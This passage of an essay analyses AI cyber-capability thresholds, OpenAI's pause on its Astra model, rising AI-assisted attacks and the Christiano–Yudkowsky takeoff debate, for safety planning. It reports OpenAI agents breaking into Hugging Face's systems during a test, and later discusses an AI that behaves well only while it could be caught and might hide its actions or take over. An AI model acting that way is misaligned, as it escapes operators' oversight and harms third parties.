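The public learned of the finding within a day. OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, but its warning about biology then was about future models. In August 2026 it was warning about a model it had already built. If warning time ends when the ability exists, there were four weeks of warning for biology and none for Astra.

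OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises that if a model under development reaches the Critical level, safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI set this rule in April 2025, almost 16 months before the tests of Astra, but not all the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 18 August a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold while staff moved it to more secure systems. It also says that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

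OpenAI therefore kept its promise largely by stopping work until the necessary safeguards were in place, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But the promise covers all of development, and Astra may have had the ability for some time before the tests revealed it. Outsiders can't tell how long it was under the older controls during that time.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. Before the Astra finding, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's *Path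 to Astra* (2026) says the two-week training pause came after that incident, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

Most plausibly, the accident led to the two-week pause, while the test result brought the extra rules for Astra and prolonged the delay. If so, the accident had already prompted OpenAI to start strengthening its security when the tripwire went off. Without the accident, that work would probably have begun later and the delay might have been longer.

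OpenAI restarted the large run 22 days after its finding, and after 26 days it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. By then, Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could move this fast because it controlled its own systems and the timing of the release. Network defenders elsewhere, who controlled neither, had 25 days between the first notice and the announcement that Astra would soon be available, although OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

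An independent measurement followed on 1 December, 116 days after OpenAI's notice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range yet and one of a series it had built since April with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The range has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in. Both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

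In spring, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In June, Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which suggested an isolated jump. The Astra results suggest a faster trend, although success on a new range cannot be placed on the old time-horizon chart. AISI now describes a rapid advance since April, and the NCSC titled its December post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of progress caught AISI off guard. AISI's surprise is significant because few organisations had followed the trend more closely or put more work into building harder tests.

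### From April to the autumn attacks

The earliest warning about the attacks themselves came in May 2025, long before Mythos Preview, when the NCSC published an assessment forecasting that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on known weaknesses that organisations had not fixed. The NCSC also expected capable open models to lower the barrier for less skilled groups. The forecast was about harm and gave only a loose date and no threshold, but it described well what happened about 16 months later.

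In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 22 September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise to come, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

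These statements can all be true, because the November figures on exploitation and the later report do not measure quite the same thing. But they show how slowly harm becomes visible. If the rise began at the start of September, the agency best placed to see it took 12 weeks to announce it, and anyone who waited for evidence of harm before acting would have started about three months after the harm began.

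Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, 21 weeks, or nearly five months, before 1 September. That is far too short for a safeguard that takes 18 months, but it was long enough to put many of the defences that mattered in place, because they already existed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An organisation that had put off routine repairs could have made them in that time. But an NCSC official argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and that ideas for autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on.

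The NCSC also stressed that the attacks were not novel. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A policy threshold based on whether a model can defeat well-protected systems would not have given warning of this, because the attackers mostly got into poorly protected ones.

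The order of events also doesn't show that Mythos Preview, or any later model, caused the rise. The NCSC pointed to freely available hacking software, used with cheap open models or with access that resellers had sold illegally, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to its partners. People were already misusing AI for hacking well before April. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Part of the autumn rise may have come from attackers learning to use models they already had in the spring.

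## What the takeoff debate should ask about

Claude Mythos Preview was probably several months ahead of the cyber trend. People who study AI risk have long argued about whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, will bring a far larger surprise. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build, begun at the first sign of takeoff, would be ready early in a slow takeoff, might be ready during a moderate one, and would come too late in a fast one.

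### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a "slow" takeoff that most people would find alarmingly fast. He defined this as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% he treated as normal. Neither doubling has happened, so his definition can't yet settle who was right.

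Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and nearly as useful, so someone usually builds it first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else would almost certainly have profited from spending half as much on a weaker AI that could still transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

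In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it online. In the published transcript, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come before the decisive one, but he thinks they may come only hours before it or have almost no effect on the world.

One of Yudkowsky's comparisons is with a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, about one neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A change of 0.2% separates a reaction that dies out from one that runs away, and he expects something similar when an AI becomes good enough at improving itself.

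His other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that people have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. He infers that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities at once. Christiano considers the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

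Christiano thinks big jumps happen mainly where few people have been trying. In his view, progress in Go looked sudden because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He did not expect a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year.

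*Foom and Doom 1* raises a harder problem for the gradual view. Smooth progress requires some obstacle that keeps impressive AI from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and the post finds no such obstacle. Limited computing power is a plausible one. Anthropic has given it as a reason why making researchers much more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount.

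Even a gradual takeoff may leave little time. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of all AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would fall within 12 months of the first. A safeguard that takes 18 months to develop would be late if work began at the first doubling. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that this sequence has begun, because Christiano was describing the whole field and gave the later intervals only as an illustration.

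### Trying to find a bet

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept claiming past developments as wins for his view without having predicted them. He argued that if some AI will leap from useless to world-changing, people should already see smaller leaps of the same kind. He forecast that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two.

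Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve for a fixed budget. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index can now serve as the Y-axis, which supports Christiano. But neither shows the level at which AI becomes dangerous, which was closer to Yudkowsky's concern.

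In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano described one disagreement that he and Yudkowsky put on record in early 2022. Christiano thought there was an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, it should about double an observer's odds on his view relative to Christiano's. That is modest evidence, and it is about how soon the ability came rather than how abruptly.

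The progress may even have been fairly smooth. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from OpenAI's o3, which had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes and had been out for about three months. The post adds six months for the gap between a company's internal and public models. If the horizon doubles every three months, nine months of progress brings it to 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem.

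A reader replied that it is suspicious to call a result predictable after the fact, and the calculation does depend heavily on its assumptions. The post had shortened the doubling time from four months to three because mathematics is easy to check. With the original four months, the calculation gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough. With a three-month doubling time but no six-month gap, it gives only 40 minutes.

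Christiano's 8% was a better forecast for a planner than it looks. If the event had been dangerous, an 8% chance would have justified a small precaution. An official who heard "unlikely" and did nothing would have made a larger mistake than Christiano did.

### No agreed alarm

Four years before this debate, Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect a clear signal. His essay, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care.

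Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. Every sign before AGI arrived would be open to dispute, and people waiting for agreement would act too late or not at all.

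He also thought experts' sense of how hard a problem is would give little warning. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, then helped achieve it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If people at the front of a field can be so wrong, most of their colleagues, who know less about the leading project, will probably notice even later that a breakthrough is close.

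The events of 2026 mostly support Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would be disputed. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had access to much of the private evidence and still did not all agree on whether the July models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and outsiders had even less reason to agree.

But a small group can agree on an alarm in advance, even if the public can't. OpenAI had decided how it would respond to Critical cyber ability long before it tested Astra, so it could stop some of the work within a day without persuading the public first. Yudkowsky's argument is a very strong case against waiting for a consensus, but a much weaker one against a tripwire that binds the people who run the test. It is also a reason for them to settle the response before the result comes in, when nobody has to look foolish by raising the alarm.

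### Jumps measured in years

Researchers can define "abrupt" more precisely by counting how many years of ordinary progress happened at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity this way. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now raises it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

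AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. Its researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Only ten of those events caused a large jump that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. The most famous jump came from nuclear weapons, which advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

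These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst uses to extend the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically.

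Neither of the two AI trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) contained a jump of even ten years' progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend. Computer chess improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that Grace calls a point four years above the trend "eye-catching". This supports Christiano's suspicion, which he repeated in a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

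By this measure, Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months is only about a seventeenth of the smallest jump that AI Impacts would count. But an agency that had expected the model's level of ability in eight months, and planned around that date, would have had one month left. Epoch AI's interval for the lead is 3 to 13 months. At the low end, the agency would have had five months left, and at the high end it would have been five months late.

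A tripwire would not have given the agency much more warning. In the earlier example with eight months of warning, testers set the tripwire six months of progress below the dangerous level. A jump of seven months' progress that began just under the tripwire would clear that gap before the next test. The warning would fall from eight months to two, and those two would depend on harm starting six months after the ability appeared.

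The historical cut-offs are too coarse for AI progress this fast. A moderate discontinuity means a jump of ten years' progress, which is about 28 doublings at METR's post-2023 doubling time of 130.8 days. That would multiply the time horizon by about 250 million, so a model with a five-hour horizon would have to be followed by one that could do tasks more than 140,000 years long. Progress could stay continuous by AI Impacts' standard and still be too fast for any government's schedule to be useful.

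### Foreseen or not, smooth or not

Whether people foresaw an advance is a separate question from whether it broke a trend. The table gives an example of each combination and the warning a well-informed planner could have had.

| | Continuous | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen, or foreseeable from known trends | AI matching human experts on RE-Bench, 2025. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result 1.13. Warning: about 12 months. | The first intercontinental missile, 1957. Jump: about 500 years. Warning: up to 13 years. |
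| Unforeseen | Gold at the mathematics olympiad, 2025. Forecasts from 2022 were 8% and over 16%. Warning: about 12 months, after AI reached the silver standard in July 2024. | A superconductor that works above 90 K, 1987. Jump: 140 years. Warning: about one year. |

Only the missile was a danger, so the other entries show how long planners would have had if those advances had been dangerous too. On that assumption, a safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare could have been ready in all four cases, but one that takes 18 months could have been ready only for the missile, the most abrupt advance. These cases refute the idea that smooth progress always gives more warning than a jump, but four chosen cases can't show how often each combination happens.

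Grace explains why the missile was foreseeable. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone following both trends could have predicted that weapons would be delivered much faster as soon as rockets had the range. The 13 years in the table are counted from 1944, when German V-2 rockets were already setting altitude records.

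A 1957 theory led physicists to believe that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected material, a ceramic, that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90 K. The first discovery was only slightly above the old trend, but a physicist who recognized how unusual the material was had reason to expect further increases.

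### Why smooth progress may give no warning

If an ability doubles every month and testers check it every three months, it grows eightfold between tests. With a tripwire at a quarter of the dangerous level, a model can pass both the tripwire and the dangerous level between one test and the next. Testers would then get no warning from the tripwire, even though the ability grew smoothly.

Smooth improvement in the parts of a task can also make the whole task possible rather suddenly. Imagine an attack with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed:

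| Success rate on each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who tried only the whole attack would see almost nothing when each step succeeds 80% of the time, and a serious threat at 95%. Measuring each step would have given earlier warning. This is a good argument for Narayanan's advice to measure how close systems are getting to a dangerous ability, but testers can do this only if they know what the steps are.

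The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, followed a similar pattern. Early planes were no faster than ocean liners, but they gained speed and range year by year. The record for crossing the ocean didn't change until a plane had the range to make the trip. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped by as much as it would have in centuries at the earlier rate of progress.

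Economic output is an especially poor source of early warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. If AI-driven activity starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%, total growth is about 4% in the first year and still below 7% in the third, but reaches 24% in the sixth. A finance ministry watching only total growth would miss several doublings of AI-driven activity.

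*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model it discusses, Tom Davidson estimates that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. To fit an 18-month safeguard into those three years, officials would have to recognize that the period had begun and act in its first half.

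### Why a jump need not be a surprise

An abrupt change leaves enough time if people understood beforehand what might cause it and prepared for it. The post-quantum encryption standards, for example, were ready before AI found weaknesses in older methods. People also foresaw the technique behind reasoning models, but few rules took it into account, so the foresight did little to protect anyone. A forecast of a method provides usable warning time only when someone turns it into a safeguard, or at least into a list of early signs to watch for.

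A jump can also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Grace found that 15 of the 38 historical trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but reasoning models fit it, since scores first jumped and then rose more steeply. So a planner who sees a jump should also shorten the schedule for the next threshold.

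### Learning from weaker systems

Gradualists can fairly reply that even if smooth progress doesn't guarantee enough warning, it will produce intermediate systems that people can learn from. *Continuity Assumptions* describes developers who constantly test a model for deception while training it. If progress is continuous, the model will be bad at deceiving people before it is good at it. Developers can then study the model while it is still bad at deception, find out which remedies work, and show the evidence to people who doubted the danger. They can also slow down or stop training when the model's ability to deceive starts improving faster.

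On this view, society gets more than one attempt, because a company that makes a mistake with a moderately capable system can correct it before building a stronger one, and may be able to use the weaker system to help. Developers would have to check their systems often enough and be willing to stop, but they wouldn't have to forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

Critics reply that smooth progress is useless if it happens faster than people can respond. One imagines an AI that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. The post's author answers that developers control the training and could stop it partway. That works if they have set up automatic checks beforehand, but a monthly review board would be too slow. The critic adds that even two years would probably be wasted, because the hard safety problems would take longer to solve and competition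 would prevent a pause.

Their more serious objection is that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Developers cannot safely let a model practise taking over the world, so a system that could do it will face that choice for the first time in real use. Good behaviour from models that never had the option is limited evidence of how that system will behave. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2021, arguing that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well because its operators would catch it. That reason disappears once the AI can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in behaviour.

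This objection is strongest for AI systems that might act against their operators and matters much less for misuse, where the model doesn't have to hide anything. If a model gives novices slightly better advice about pathogens than its predecessor did, a filter that worked on the predecessor needs checking and perhaps strengthening, but we have no special reason to expect it to fail all at once. Gradualists therefore have a stronger case about the biology and cyber thresholds than about loss of control.

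### How early a danger could arrive

For someone scheduling a safeguard, the most useful quantity is how early the danger might plausibly arrive compared with how long the safeguard takes. As before, L is the time needed to put the safeguard in place. Let E be the number of months by which the danger could plausibly beat the forecast. Work has to begin when the forecast date is still

L + E

months away. If L is 18 and E is 7, that means starting 25 months ahead. If E is 13, it means starting 31 months ahead.

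Past forecasts give some idea of E. For the first two rows of the table, the calculation assumes that scores rose steadily through 2025.

| Forecast | How early the level arrived | E divided by an 18-month L |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score for the end of 2025 | Under 1 month | Under 0.1 |
| Cybench score for the end of 2025 | About 5 months | 0.3 |
| Cyber trend, at Mythos Preview's level | 7 months (3 to 13) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7) |
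| ECI score of 147.5, at the pace of non-reasoning models | About 23 months | 1.3 |

The forecasts cover different lengths of time, and the table leaves out those that proved too early, such as the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified. Preparing too early wastes money but doesn't leave anyone unprotected, so planners should care less about the average error than about how early the danger could come.

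When E is a small fraction of L, a forecast date is a reasonable basis for a schedule, because starting a few months early wastes little compared with the whole project. When E is larger than L, the forecast is little help in deciding when to begin. The planner can start immediately, find a faster safeguard, or do the slowest parts in advance. For a measure that takes only a month, such as an emergency order that officials have already drafted, an error of seven months would make the date nearly useless, but a good tripwire could give enough notice without a date.

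People can use this calculation without settling the takeoff debate. Someone who expects gradual takeoff can still conclude that E is large, because the curve is steep and the measurements are poor, while a person who expects sudden takeoff can agree that E is probably a matter of months for a particular kind of network attack over the next year.

Continuity still affects how far anyone can trust the estimate of E. A forecaster who calculates E from several years of smooth progress will get a small number, and if the trend then breaks, that number will be wrong at the worst time. Yudkowsky in effect argues that the error that matters most will be far larger than any in the record. Planners can allow for this by keeping some protections in place permanently, especially where a single failure would be irreversible.

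It matters even more for deciding what safeguard to build. If the systems of 2028 are more capable versions of today's, engineers can test safeguards now and expect most of the lessons to carry over. If they differ in some fundamental way, an agency could begin 31 months ahead, finish on time, and still have built a safeguard against the wrong kind of system.
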